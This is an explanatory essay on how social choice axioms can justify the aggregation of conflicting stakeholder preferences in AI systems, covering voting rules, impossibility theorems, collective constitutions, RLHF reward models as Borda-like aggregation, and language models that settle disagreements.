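# Justifying how an AI system aggregated conflicting stakeholder preferences

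## Conflicting preferences, voting rules and axioms

Many people can have a stake in how one AI system behaves, and they often want different things from it. Whoever runs the system has to combine their preferences into a single rule of conduct, written constitution, or reward signal (the score that training pushes a model to raise). This is called preference aggregation, and it leaves some people without the policy they preferred. If one of them asks why, one way to answer is to derive the outcome, step by step, from general principles of fair aggregation that she may already accept. These principles, called axioms, come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Most of the research on such answers deals with small elections rather than AI systems, but the elections pose the same problem in a form that a reader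 can check by hand.

### One set of views, two winners

Suppose five stakeholders must decide how a chatbot answers a disputed question. Under policy a, the chatbot names the position that the evidence seems to favour. Under policy b, it describes the main positions without choosing one, and under policy c, it declines to answer. Three stakeholders rank a over b over c. The other two dislike a chatbot that takes sides, so they rank b over c over a.

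The full record of these rankings is called a profile. A voting rule is a function that maps every possible profile to a winner, or to a set of tied winners. Adopting a rule therefore commits the group to an outcome even for views that nobody has yet expressed.

The simplest rule, plurality, counts first places and elects a by 3 to 2. A second approach compares the policies two at a time. Three of the five stakeholders prefer a to both b and c, so a wins both contests. An alternative that beats every other one in such contests is a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 for electing it. The Borda rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda presented to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, gives an alternative one point for each alternative ranked below it on each ballot. Policy a gets two points from each of its three supporters and none from the other two stakeholders,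 for a total of 6. Policy b gets one point from each of the three and two from each of the other two, for a total of 7. Policy c gets 2 points, so the Borda rule elects b.

A majority ranks policy a first, and nobody ranks policy b last. Each fact is a reasonable ground for choosing that policy, so the same preferences, correctly counted, can support either one.

Plurality and the head-to-head majorities agree here. If two more stakeholders join who rank c over b over a, four of the seven now prefer b to a and five prefer b to c. Plurality still elects a, with three first places out of seven, because it ignores everything below the top of each ballot. Head-to-head comparisons, however, may not produce a Condorcet winner. If three voters rank a over b over c, b over c over a, and c over a over b, respectively, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1. Theorists have catalogued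 dozens of rules that elect the Condorcet winner when one exists but handle such cycles differently.

So the choice of rule needs its own defence. In *Explainability in Mechanism Design*, a survey of how researchers explain collective decisions, Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) write that a dissatisfied participant can easily challenge the result because no single rule is uniquely correct. They add that a good answer has to show what is wrong with the rival outcome as well as what is right with the chosen one.

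### Seven axioms

An axiom is a precisely stated principle that a voting rule may satisfy or violate. Boixel and Endriss (2020) worked with seven axioms in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*.

| Axiom | What it demands | Small case |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Exchanging ballots between voters leaves the outcome unchanged. | Whichever three of the five stakeholders hold the majority view, the same policy wins. |
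| Neutrality | Renaming the alternatives renames the winners in the same way. | If a wins, and every voter then exchanges a and b on her ballot, b wins. |
| Pareto principle | If every voter ranks x above y, then y does not win. | All five stakeholders rank b above c, so c cannot win. |
| Condorcet principle | A Condorcet winner wins alone. | Policy a beats b and c by 3 to 2 each, so only a wins. |
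| Reinforcement | If two separate groups have winners in common, exactly those win when the groups vote together. | One group elects a and b, another elects b and c; together they elect b. |
| Cancellation | If every head-to-head comparison ends level, all alternatives win. | One voter ranks a over b over c, another c over b over a; all three tie. |
| Faithfulness | A lone voter gets her top alternative and nothing else. | A single voter ranks b first, so b wins alone. |

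On the chatbot profile, the Pareto principle rules out c, and the Condorcet principle then selects a. Supporters of b can appeal to the axioms behind the Borda rule, which H. Peyton Young proved in 1974 is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation together. Because both sides can cite axioms, saying that the outcome "follows from fairness axioms" does not settle the disagreement without specifying which ones.

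How often the Borda rule conflicts with the Condorcet principle depends on the size of the election. Boixel and Endriss examined all 216 profiles that three voters can form over three alternatives. A Condorcet winner exists in 204 of them. The Borda rule selects that winner alone in all but 18 of these, and in the other 18 the rule declares a tie that includes the Condorcet winner. With five voters, the Condorcet winner can lose outright under the Borda rule, as the chatbot case shows.

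### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that some short lists of appealing axioms cannot all be satisfied at once. His theorem concerns procedures that turn a profile into a collective ranking of all the alternatives, whereas a voting rule, as defined here, returns only winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives his four conditions. The procedure must handle any coherent individual preferences (unrestricted domain). It must respect unanimous preferences (weak Pareto). No one person's strict preferences may always determine the group's (non-dictatorship). The group's ranking of two alternatives may depend only on how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). No procedure meets all four conditions when there are three or more alternatives and a finite number of voters.

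The last condition is the least obvious, and the Borda rule shows what breaking it looks like. Let the two stakeholders who rank b over c over a move c to the bottom, so that they rank b over a over c. Nobody has changed their view of a against b. Yet the totals become 8 for a and 7 for b, and a overtakes b. (The same sensitivity gives voters a motive for strategic voting, that is, for misreporting their lower ranks.)

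Majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions when there are only two alternatives. With more, a procedure can meet three of the four, as the Borda rule does. The conflict between the conditions can also disappear when people's preferences have some structure. Duncan Black showed that head-to-head majorities produce a proper ranking when preferences are single-peaked, which means that the alternatives fit on a line and each voter likes them less the further they lie from the voter's favourite on either side. Morreau (2014) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the three-voter cycle above cannot be single-peaked. The chatbot profile is single-peaked, because every stakeholder's ranking has one peak on the line from taking a side, through setting out the positions, to declining. The majorities rank a first, b second and c third. The Borda rule still elects b, so the disagreement between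 the two camps does not result from Arrow's theorem, and citing the theorem would not resolve it.

A second impossibility result is more relevant to that dispute because it concerns two of the seven axioms. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that with three or more alternatives, no voting rule satisfies both the Condorcet principle and reinforcement, which they call consistency. Their version of the Condorcet principle also covers alternatives that tie some of their contests. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, found a proof that needs only five voters if the rule is also anonymous and neutral. Their proof is short enough to follow here.

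In a group of two voters, one ranks a over b over c and the other ranks b over a over c. The Pareto principle excludes c (Brandt and colleagues avoid this axiom with a slightly longer proof). The positions of a and b mirror each other, so both must win. A second group of three voters forms the cycle described earlier. Their ballots treat the three alternatives symmetrically, so all three alternatives must win. Only a and b win in both groups, so reinforcement requires exactly a and b to win when all five vote together. But among the five, a beats both b and c by 3 to 2. The Condorcet principle therefore requires a to win alone, and no rule can satisfy both requirements.

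In that five-voter profile, a and b each have two first places, two second places and one third place. Any rule that awards points by position gives them equal scores, so the Borda rule returns the tie that reinforcement requires.

Without the assumptions of anonymity and neutrality, the conflict appears only with more voters. Brandt and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a large set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and found that the conflict becomes unavoidable at eight voters. They also built a rule that avoids it with up to seven voters, but that rule treats the alternatives unequally. Any serious public consultation has more than eight participants, so its organisers have to give up one of the two axioms as a general guarantee.

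Under the theorem, a rule must break one of the axioms for some set of ballots, but a particular set may create no conflict between them. Boixel and Endriss even found all seven axioms compatible for three voters and three alternatives, provided that reinforcement applies only to groups drawn from those three voters. Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, satisfies all seven in that setting.

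Young and Levenglick pointed to another way out, which is to choose a collective ranking instead of a winner. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, summed over all ballots. On the chatbot profile that is a over b over c, with four disagreements. Kemeny's rule is the only neutral procedure that satisfies both the Condorcet principle and a version of reinforcement for rankings. This seems weaker than it first sounds, because that version applies only when two groups have a whole ranking in common. If two committees agree on the first choice but differ further down, their shared favourite is not guaranteed to stay first when their ballots are combined. Someone who cares mainly about which policy the chatbot follows would probably want that guarantee.

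### Three things a loser can ask for

Suppose the organisers use the Borda rule and adopt b. A member of the defeated majority might ask how they computed the result. They can explain it, in the everyday sense, by showing her the ballots and the totals of 6, 7 and 2 so that she can check the arithmetic. This explanation gives her no reason to think that counting points was the right way to decide.

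She might accept the arithmetic but ask why she should accept the outcome. She would then be asking for a justification, which has to appeal to norms she could share, such as the four axioms behind the Borda rule. Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues similarly define justification as accounting for a decision in terms of acceptable societal norms, and report that research on collective decisions has studied it more than any other kind of answer. Researchers use the word "explanation" in different ways. In formal work on axioms, it means the steps in a justification that lead from the axioms to the outcome, while in studies with human participants it can mean any reason the researchers show them.

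A dissatisfied participant might instead want the decision reopened. To contest it, she needs grounds, for instance that the organisers recorded a ballot wrongly or chose the rule after seeing the votes. She also needs somebody with the authority to act on those grounds, which a written justification cannot provide. The survey notes that a rejected loan applicant can at least learn what would improve her chances next time. It argues that explanations of collective decisions cannot offer this, and that the dissatisfied participant "needs to make peace with it" once the mechanism has respected the required principles of fairness. Helping participants accept an outcome is a reasonable aim for a justification, but a poor reason to deny them an appeal.

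### Axioms for participants

Theorists have mostly used axioms to compare rules, and so to persuade whoever has the power to adopt one. Procaccia (2019) argued in *Axioms Should Explain Solutions* that in real applications, axioms should mainly be used to explain particular outcomes to the people who took part. An axiom would then both guide the design of a rule and explain its individual outcomes.

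Procaccia's model was Spliddit, a website that divides rent and goods. Its rent calculator guarantees envy-freeness, meaning that no tenant would be better off with another room at that room's price, and it shows each tenant why this holds for her. In Procaccia's example, a tenant who valued the master bedroom at $535 gets it for $290, a gain of $245. The second floor would have given her the same gain, while the basement, which she valued at $64, would have cost $554, a loss of $490. She can check this against the valuations she gave. Procaccia believed that such explanations make people more likely to accept a division. He cited more than 124,000 users by April 2018 but called his evidence anecdotal, and people may have used the site because the calculator was useful, whatever they thought of the explanations.

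Voting had nothing comparable. Procaccia wrote that the Condorcet principle explains an outcome very well, but only when a Condorcet winner exists. Reinforcement links several profiles, so voters would have to reason about elections that did not take place. People who used RoboVote, a voting website he helped launch, to choose papers for a conference award wrote in to ask for more explanation than the site gave. Sometimes the team could point out that the winner happened to be a Condorcet winner, or that several simple rules chose the same winner. This did not produce a general method of explanation, and he left open whether voting could have one.

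Quoting the theorem that characterises a voting rule does little to justify a particular outcome. In the university lecture *Explainability in Social Choice*, Endriss (2024) lists four problems: few rules have such theorems, some of the theorems rely on unattractive axioms, audiences cannot be expected to understand them, and they cover every possible set of ballots when only one is in question. He instead applies axioms directly to the ballots at hand. For example, suppose two voters rank a over b over c and a third ranks c over b over a. By faithfulness, the first voter alone would elect a. The other two have opposite rankings, so by cancellation all three options would tie. By reinforcement, the full group elects the only option that wins in both cases, which is a.

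Every step there concerns ballots that somebody cast. In the chatbot profile, however, all five stakeholders rank b above c, so no subgroup of them is perfectly tied and cancellation never applies. Plurality satisfies the other three of the Borda rule's axioms, and it elects a. An argument from those four axioms to b therefore has to bring in ballots that none of the five stakeholders submitted.

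## Where AI systems aggregate people's views

The five stakeholders in the chatbot example submitted complete rankings, and a known rule then determined the winner. AI developers seldom work this way. A few have asked members of the public to write and vote on principles. Many pay people to compare pairs of answers and then train a model on the pooled comparisons. Language models also draft statements on behalf of groups and pick options for people who disagree. These procedures differ greatly in the justification the organisers could give the people who lose.

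Developers have often treated disagreement between raters as noise around a single correct answer, so that combining ratings is like averaging several measurements of the same table, and nobody loses. This view seems adequate when raters disagree about whether a sum is right, but it does not fit the chatbot's policy on disputed questions, where the two camps want different things and neither has made a mistake. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues objected to the noise view in a 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They argued that people's input can truly diverge, and that social choice theory can help decide whom to ask, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in their research survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that fitting one score to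 conflicting judgments is preference aggregation, even if developers call it something else.

### Collective constitutions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a training method called Constitutional AI. A language model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, the constitution, and its choices replace much of the human feedback otherwise needed for training. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to supply the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) documents the process closely enough for an outsider to trace most of the decisions.

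They recruited 1,002 adults to mirror the US population in age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Before adding a statement, a participant had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if fewer were available. The group contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

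Only 275 statements remained after moderation. Staff removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything too garbled to understand. They also removed requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They reworded statements instead of deleting them where they could. They had started the discussion with 21 example statements of their own, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution.

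Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote. It places each person on a two-dimensional map, with similar voters close together, and a clustering algorithm then divides the map. Here it found two groups. (Their published sizes, 708 and 386, add up to 92 more than the reported number of participants.) For each statement s, the researchers computed its group-aware consensus, or GAC:

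GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Each group has one factor, which is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. The probability has to be estimated because most participants voted on only a fraction of the statements.

Multiplying the probabilities gives each group something close to a veto. The lowest score among the selected statements was 0.723. Even if everyone in group A endorsed a statement, it needed 72.3% support in group B, and a statement equally popular in both needed about 85% in each. The formula does not include group size, so the smaller group counted as much as the larger.

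A statement can fail even when a majority of every group supports it. If 55% of each group agrees, the score is 0.30, far below the cut-off, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". But the formula protects only the minorities that the clustering finds. If a tenth of each group rejects a statement and everyone else accepts it, the score is 0.81 and the statement passes, so a minority spread evenly across the groups could lose every time.

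The team based the cut-off on the size of Anthropic's existing constitution, not on a principle of fairness. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted a text of similar length and density, partly because they had not adapted the training algorithm. Three people then merged similar statements by hand so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight, reducing ten statements about bias and objectivity to four, for example. Finally, staff turned each statement into an instruction beginning "Choose the response that", which produced a constitution of 75 principles.

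One participant proposed that the AI put the common good above individual preferences, and another proposed roughly the opposite. Neither statement won enough support across the two groups. The organisers could show either participant how each group voted, the resulting score and the cut-off, and the participant could check the calculation because Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and their code. To justify the outcome as well, the organisers would have to defend multiplying the probabilities, dividing people into those two groups and stopping at 95 ideas. They acknowledge that the cut-off had no true reference point. Most of the seven axioms would need restating before they applied, because participants approved or rejected separate statements and did not rank alternatives. Participants also did not vote on which principle should prevail when two conflict.

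OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started from its existing Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked four candidate answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

OpenAI's researchers compared the participants' rankings with those of a reasoning model, which ranked the same four answers by applying the Spec. They did not use the participants' rankings to elect an answer, although voters submit rankings of the same kind. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers drafted amendments to close the largest gaps, and in a parallel version of the process a reasoning model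 did the drafting.

The company's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. They weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that do not show up in single prompts, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

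A participant whose preference lost could look up the rankings, which OpenAI published, and could perhaps learn the reviewers' reason. She could not get a derivation of the result from axioms, because no voting rule connected the rankings to it. That does not make the decision a bad one, since the reviewers' concerns seem legitimate and people judging one prompt at a time are poorly placed to weigh them. But OpenAI still made the decision, with advice from the public.

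In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still described much the same arrangement, in which anyone at the company can propose changes and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the guidance around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The 80% agreement concerned the 2025 text, so it is not evidence that the same people would endorse the new one.

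### Reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This process aggregates the raters' preferences using a rule that nobody has told them, though they may not think of it as voting.

The usual reward model relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer y a score r(y) and assumes that the chance of y beating another answer z depends only on the difference between their scores:

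P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

Two options with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and an option that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. The formula does not include who made each comparison. If a beats b 60% of the time, the reason may be that all raters lean slightly towards a, or that three of five raters always choose a and the other two always choose b. The fitted scores are the same in both cases.

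Suppose the five stakeholders compare the three chatbot policies, and the developers sample every pair equally often. Policy a beats b in 60% of comparisons and beats c in 60%, while b beats c every time. No set of scores can reproduce all three figures, so the fitted scores must misstate at least one. Scores that put a above b and b far above c would put a even further above c, and a would then have to beat c in far more than 60% of comparisons.

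A short calculation shows the form of the compromise. At the best fit, the derivative of the fitting error with respect to each score r(y) is zero. This derivative is the predicted number of wins for y minus the observed number, so the two are equal, and every answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. Because the predicted rate rises with the score, the answer with the higher observed average always receives the higher score.

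Policy a's average over its two opponents is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. For b it is (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7, and for c it is (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2. These are the Borda totals of 6, 7 and 2, divided by ten. Solving the equations with c's score fixed at zero gives scores of about 1.24 for a and 1.55 for b. The fitted model predicts that a beats b in only 42% of comparisons, although three of the five stakeholders prefer a to b.

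Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the link to the Borda rule for RLHF in 2024. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. It also depends on which answers the developers generate. Without policy c, policy a would have led policy b by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding near-copies of an answer or having raters who misreport their preferences can also shift the scores.

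Training can turn a small lead into a large one. In the standard setup, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where β controls how far training may move the model. Suppose the chatbot originally follows each policy equally often. With β at 1, the trained chatbot follows b 51% of the time, a 38% and c 11%. With β at 10, it follows b about 95% of the time and rarely follows the policy that most stakeholders ranked first.

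A routine step in preparing the data can reverse this result. Many developers keep only the majority verdict on each pair and discard the split as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Policy a wins two contests, b wins one and c wins none, so training now favours a. The engineer who cleans the data may be choosing between the two camps without realising it.

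Defenders of the Borda rule point out that it favours widely acceptable answers. Critics reply that it favours bland answers over those that attract both strong support and strong opposition. In practice, training does not strictly follow the Borda rule, so developers cannot justify its results with the axioms that characterise the rule, or even with the Pareto principle.

The problem arises because real reward models calculate all scores from shared parameters instead of fitting a separate score for each answer. Sharing parameters lets them score answers that no rater has seen. A very crude reward model, for example, might look only at length and have one parameter, the value of an extra word. Raters usually prefer the longer answer, so the fitted value would be positive. The model would then score a slightly longer answer above a shorter one even if every rater preferred the shorter one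 because the longer one contained an error.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied reward models that compute a weighted sum of an answer's features. They proved that, for each method in a wide family of fitting methods that includes the Bradley–Terry fit, the fitted scores can reverse a preference that all raters share. The model's crudeness does not fully explain this, because some reward model of the same form always respects every unanimous preference. In their setting, each rater's own ranking also comes from a weighted sum of the same features, so any single rater's weights would give such a model. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer reward models.

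Ge and colleagues proposed a replacement called "leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality". It considers only rankings that some weighted sum can produce and that respect all unanimous preferences. Among the answers that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most head-to-head wins, then fills each later place in the same way. If some weighted sum reproduces every majority preference, the rule returns that ranking. On the chatbot profile, it ranks a over b over c if the features allow it. The replacement therefore preserves the majority preference that the Borda rule overrides, but it does not satisfy reinforcement.

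More recently, Gölz and colleagues studied how much raters' satisfaction can suffer when developers know only which answer each rater preferred, and not by how much. They measured the loss by dividing the average satisfaction under the best possible policy by the average under the policy that training selects, and took the worst case over all populations that could have produced the same comparisons. This ratio depends on η, a measure of how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in satisfaction. When η is large and training does not keep the model close to its original behaviour, the worst-case ratio for standard reward learning is at least roughly η and at most of the order of η².

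A maximal lottery halves the lower figure, to about η/2, and no method given one comparison per rater can do better in the worst case. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities over the answers that no other set beats on average in majority comparisons. When there is a Condorcet winner, it receives all the probability, so the chatbot would follow policy a. In the three-voter cycle, each alternative receives a third. Developers can aim for this result without fitting scores by training a model to win comparisons against other versions of itself.

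Some goals require more than one comparison from each rater. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about the worse-off half would choose the first answer. One comparison per rater cannot reveal this difference, but two can be enough under fairly mild assumptions, according to the research that Halpern and colleagues review. Asking each rater for a second comparison seems a small burden if it lets developers identify whom a policy leaves worse off.

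In the worked example, developers could show the average win rates to one of the three stakeholders who preferred a. Actual feedback, however, consists of scattered comparisons over many prompts, so there is no complete profile from which to derive anything. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) suggests using axioms as an "audit vocabulary" for learned systems. For instance, developers could collect prompts on which all raters agree and count how often the reward model contradicts them. A low count would be reassuring, but it would not explain why b won.

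### Slates of generated statements

Voting rules choose from a fixed list, but a policy can be worded in practically endless ways. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by using a language model to read what participants have written in their own words, draft statements and predict how much each participant would like them. The process produces a small set of statements, called a slate, instead of a single winner.

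The slate must satisfy balanced justified representation, an axiom of proportional representation. Suppose 100 participants are to get five statements, and the process assigns each statement to 20 people as their representative. The slate violates the axiom if there is a group of 20 or more people who all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their assigned statements below that level. Large groups with a shared view therefore get a statement of their own, even if the majority dislikes it.

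The language model looks for the statement that a group of 20 of the 100 participants would all rate as highly as possible. The process adds that statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 participants who like it most and repeats the search among the remaining 80. After five rounds, every participant has a statement. The authors proved that the slate satisfies the axiom if the language model always finds the best statement and predicts the ratings correctly. They then tested how close a real model comes to this. In a survey about chatbot personalisation, 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by a slate of five statements.

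The organisers could therefore answer a dissatisfied participant by appealing directly to an axiom. They could show her which statement represents her and tell her that no sufficiently large group shares a better alternative. She would have to trust the predicted ratings unless the organisers asked people for real ones.

If the slate has two places, it can include both a and b, and none of the five stakeholders would have grounds for complaint. The difficulty returns if the chatbot needs one default. Halpern and colleagues list several ways for a system to use more than one view, which are to present them side by side, let users choose among them, or alternate between them at random. A developer who instead merges the slate into one policy has to aggregate again, and the guarantee does not cover that step.

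### Models that settle a disagreement themselves

Sometimes people tell a language model what each of them wants and ask it to decide. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what happens when nobody has specified a rule. Each case involved two users who had rated five options. In one case, one user rated options A to E 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the other rated them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. Two established methods lead to different choices here. Adding up the ratings favors option C, which has the highest total, 10. Protecting the less satisfied person favors option D, which has the highest minimum, since both people gave it a 4.

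Du built 1,000 such cases from random ratings and another 1,000 from film ratings by real users. The two methods disagreed in 600 of each 1,000, and the rest served as controls. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each saw every case under three versions of the instructions, giving 18,000 responses. The first version asked only for a joint recommendation. The second told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The third authorised the model to choose a reasonable method.

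When the instructions did not mention the method, the models usually recommended a single option even where the methods disagreed (GPT 93.3% of the time, Claude 97.9% and Qwen 96.1%). When the user kept the decision, the models recommended a single option in one of 3,600 responses. In nearly all the others, they explained which method led to which option and asked the user to choose. When the user delegated the decision, all three models always made a recommendation.

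Models instructed to consult the user still usually recommended an option when both people had the same favourite. GPT did so in every case, Claude in 98.5% and Qwen in 82.8%.

The recommendations varied widely. For cases where the two methods disagreed, the table gives the percentage of recommendations that matched the option with the highest total. Almost all the others matched the option with the highest minimum.

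| Model | Random ratings, method not mentioned | Random ratings, method delegated | Film ratings, method not mentioned | Film ratings, method delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

Lack of ability does not explain the differences, because the models found the right option in all 1,500 trials when Du told them which method to use. Repeating an identical prompt changed the recommended option in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 20.4% for Claude and 10.0% for Qwen. The percentages in the table therefore show how often a model's choices matched a method's result, not which method the model was following.

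Outcomes that vary between runs are harder to justify. An axiom such as anonymity compares the outcomes of two profiles, so it is difficult to apply when even one profile can produce several outcomes. The model can generate a reason for its choice, but that reason is weak evidence of how it chose. Du cites research by Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, who found that such explanations do not cleanly correspond to the recommendations they accompany.

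Handing the decision back to the user also creates a problem that Du's results do not settle, because the user is one of the two parties. In the example above, she rates option D at 4 and option C at 1, so once the model tells her which method leads to which option, she has an obvious motive to prefer the highest minimum. Two people would do better to agree on a method before they see its result. The model could then apply that method, and the 1,500 trials suggest it can do so reliably in small cases with numerical ratings. Du did not test larger groups, opinions in ordinary language or negotiation over several turns.

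### From the aggregate to the trained model

Justifying a constitution addresses only its text, but the people affected by a chatbot also want to know whether it follows that text. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, so they trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, kept everything else the same, and looked for differences. Some were clear. For example, the public constitution includes an instruction to choose the least scary response, and the model trained on it declined to write a very scary story about death, while the other model wrote one.

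The pattern is harder to interpret on disputed questions. The publicly guided model firmly denied that the moon landing was fake, much as policy a would require. When asked about climate change, it disclaimed any judgment of its own but reported the scientific consensus. It refused to answer survey questions about politics more often than the other model did, which resembles policy c. The public constitution favours information that "reflects all sides of a situation" and also favours facts over opinion. Nobody had ranked those principles, so the training process in effect determined which took priority in each kind of case.

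Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, measured the gap one principle at a time. They trained a small open model with eight billion parameters on 11,230 conversations, using principles drawn at random from the 58 in Anthropic's constitution. The original and trained models then answered 300 new prompts, and a separate language model judged which answer better fitted each principle. A win rate of 0.5 would mean training had made no difference.

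The average win rate over all 58 principles was 0.455, so by this measure the trained model followed its constitution slightly less well than the model that had never seen it. Results varied widely by principle. The win rate was 0.627 for avoiding aggression and 0.620 for caution about medical advice, but only 0.287 for a principle about universal equality and 0.233 for one about ethical sensitivity. The trained model tended to do better on principles about what to avoid and worse on broad principles about what to promote. It still improved on three standard safety tests, so good results on such tests do not show that a model follows each of its principles.

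These figures come from one small model, a simplified training method and an equally small automated judge, so they are weak evidence about the best current systems. In a separate test, Kyrychenko and colleagues found that positively worded principles had 27% higher odds of selecting the answer that human raters preferred. More than half the principles in the public constitution of Huang and colleagues are worded this way. If the pattern in these figures holds for larger models, training on a public constitution may be least effective at conveying the principles that best capture what people want.

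Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model can likewise satisfy an axiom while the language model trained on it does not, because strong optimisation concentrates the language model's output on a few high-scoring answers.

OpenAI acknowledges a gap between the Spec and how its own models behave. In March 2026 it explained that training may lag behind changes to the Spec, accidentally teach conflicting behaviour or generalise in unintended ways, and that it cannot cover every situation. The company released a set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Spec as possible, and reported that compliance had improved broadly over successive models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), the company said after the October revision that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text.

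An overall compliance figure can also hide who is getting the behaviour they asked for. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model meant to reflect each group's views swaps the two rates, picking A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. Across both groups, people and model both choose A half the time, so the overall match is perfect, but the model is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

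## What counts as an axiom-based justification

Most of the AI procedures described so far leave no complete profile from which anyone could derive the outcome. A small election does leave one, and Boixel and Endriss used such elections to define what a derivation must contain. Under their definition, the axioms, applied to the profile, must leave only one possible outcome, regardless of which voting rule the organisers used.

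### Four conditions

An axiom such as the Pareto principle applies to every profile and every pair of alternatives. An axiom instance is the axiom's requirement in one case, for example that c must not win on the chatbot profile because all five stakeholders rank b above c. A justification may use only axioms from an agreed list called the corpus, and it has two parts. The normative basis is the set of axioms the justification uses, and the explanation is a set of their instances that together force the outcome. Boixel and Endriss impose four conditions on these two parts.

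Explanatoriness requires that every voting rule satisfying all the instances in the explanation returns the outcome, and that this stops being true if any instance is dropped. The Pareto instance above does not meet the first requirement on its own, because it removes c but does not decide between a and b. Without the second requirement, organisers could add popular principles that the result does not need, making a result that depends on one disputed axiom seem to depend on five.

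Relevance means that every instance in the explanation comes from an axiom in the normative basis. Without this requirement, the organisers could name anonymity and the Pareto principle as their basis and then add "b wins on this profile" to the explanation. That statement is formally an axiom because some voting rules satisfy it and others do not.

Adequacy requires every axiom in the basis to belong to the corpus, so the organisers cannot invent one to suit the result. Boixel and Endriss intend the corpus to contain norms that the audience accepts, or could be expected to accept, but the definition does not ensure this.

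The last condition, nontriviality, is that at least one voting rule satisfies every axiom in the basis. Without this condition, contradictory axioms would justify any outcome, because "every rule that satisfies these axioms elects b" is true when no such rule exists, and so is the same sentence about a or c.

Boixel and Endriss apply the definition to the three-voter election described earlier, in which two voters rank a over b over c (abc) and the third ranks them cba. The normative basis consists of faithfulness, cancellation and reinforcement, and the explanation uses one instance of each. Faithfulness requires that the first voter alone elects a. Cancellation requires a three-way tie between the other two voters, whose rankings are opposite. Reinforcement then implies that the full election elects a, the only winner the two groups share. Each instance is necessary. A rule that always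 declared a three-way tie would satisfy everything except the faithfulness instance. Without the cancellation instance, a rule could elect only c from the opposed pair, so the two groups would have no winner in common and reinforcement would not apply. Without the reinforcement instance, the results for the two groups would not constrain the result of the full election. The Borda rule satisfies all three axioms, so the basis is nontrivial.

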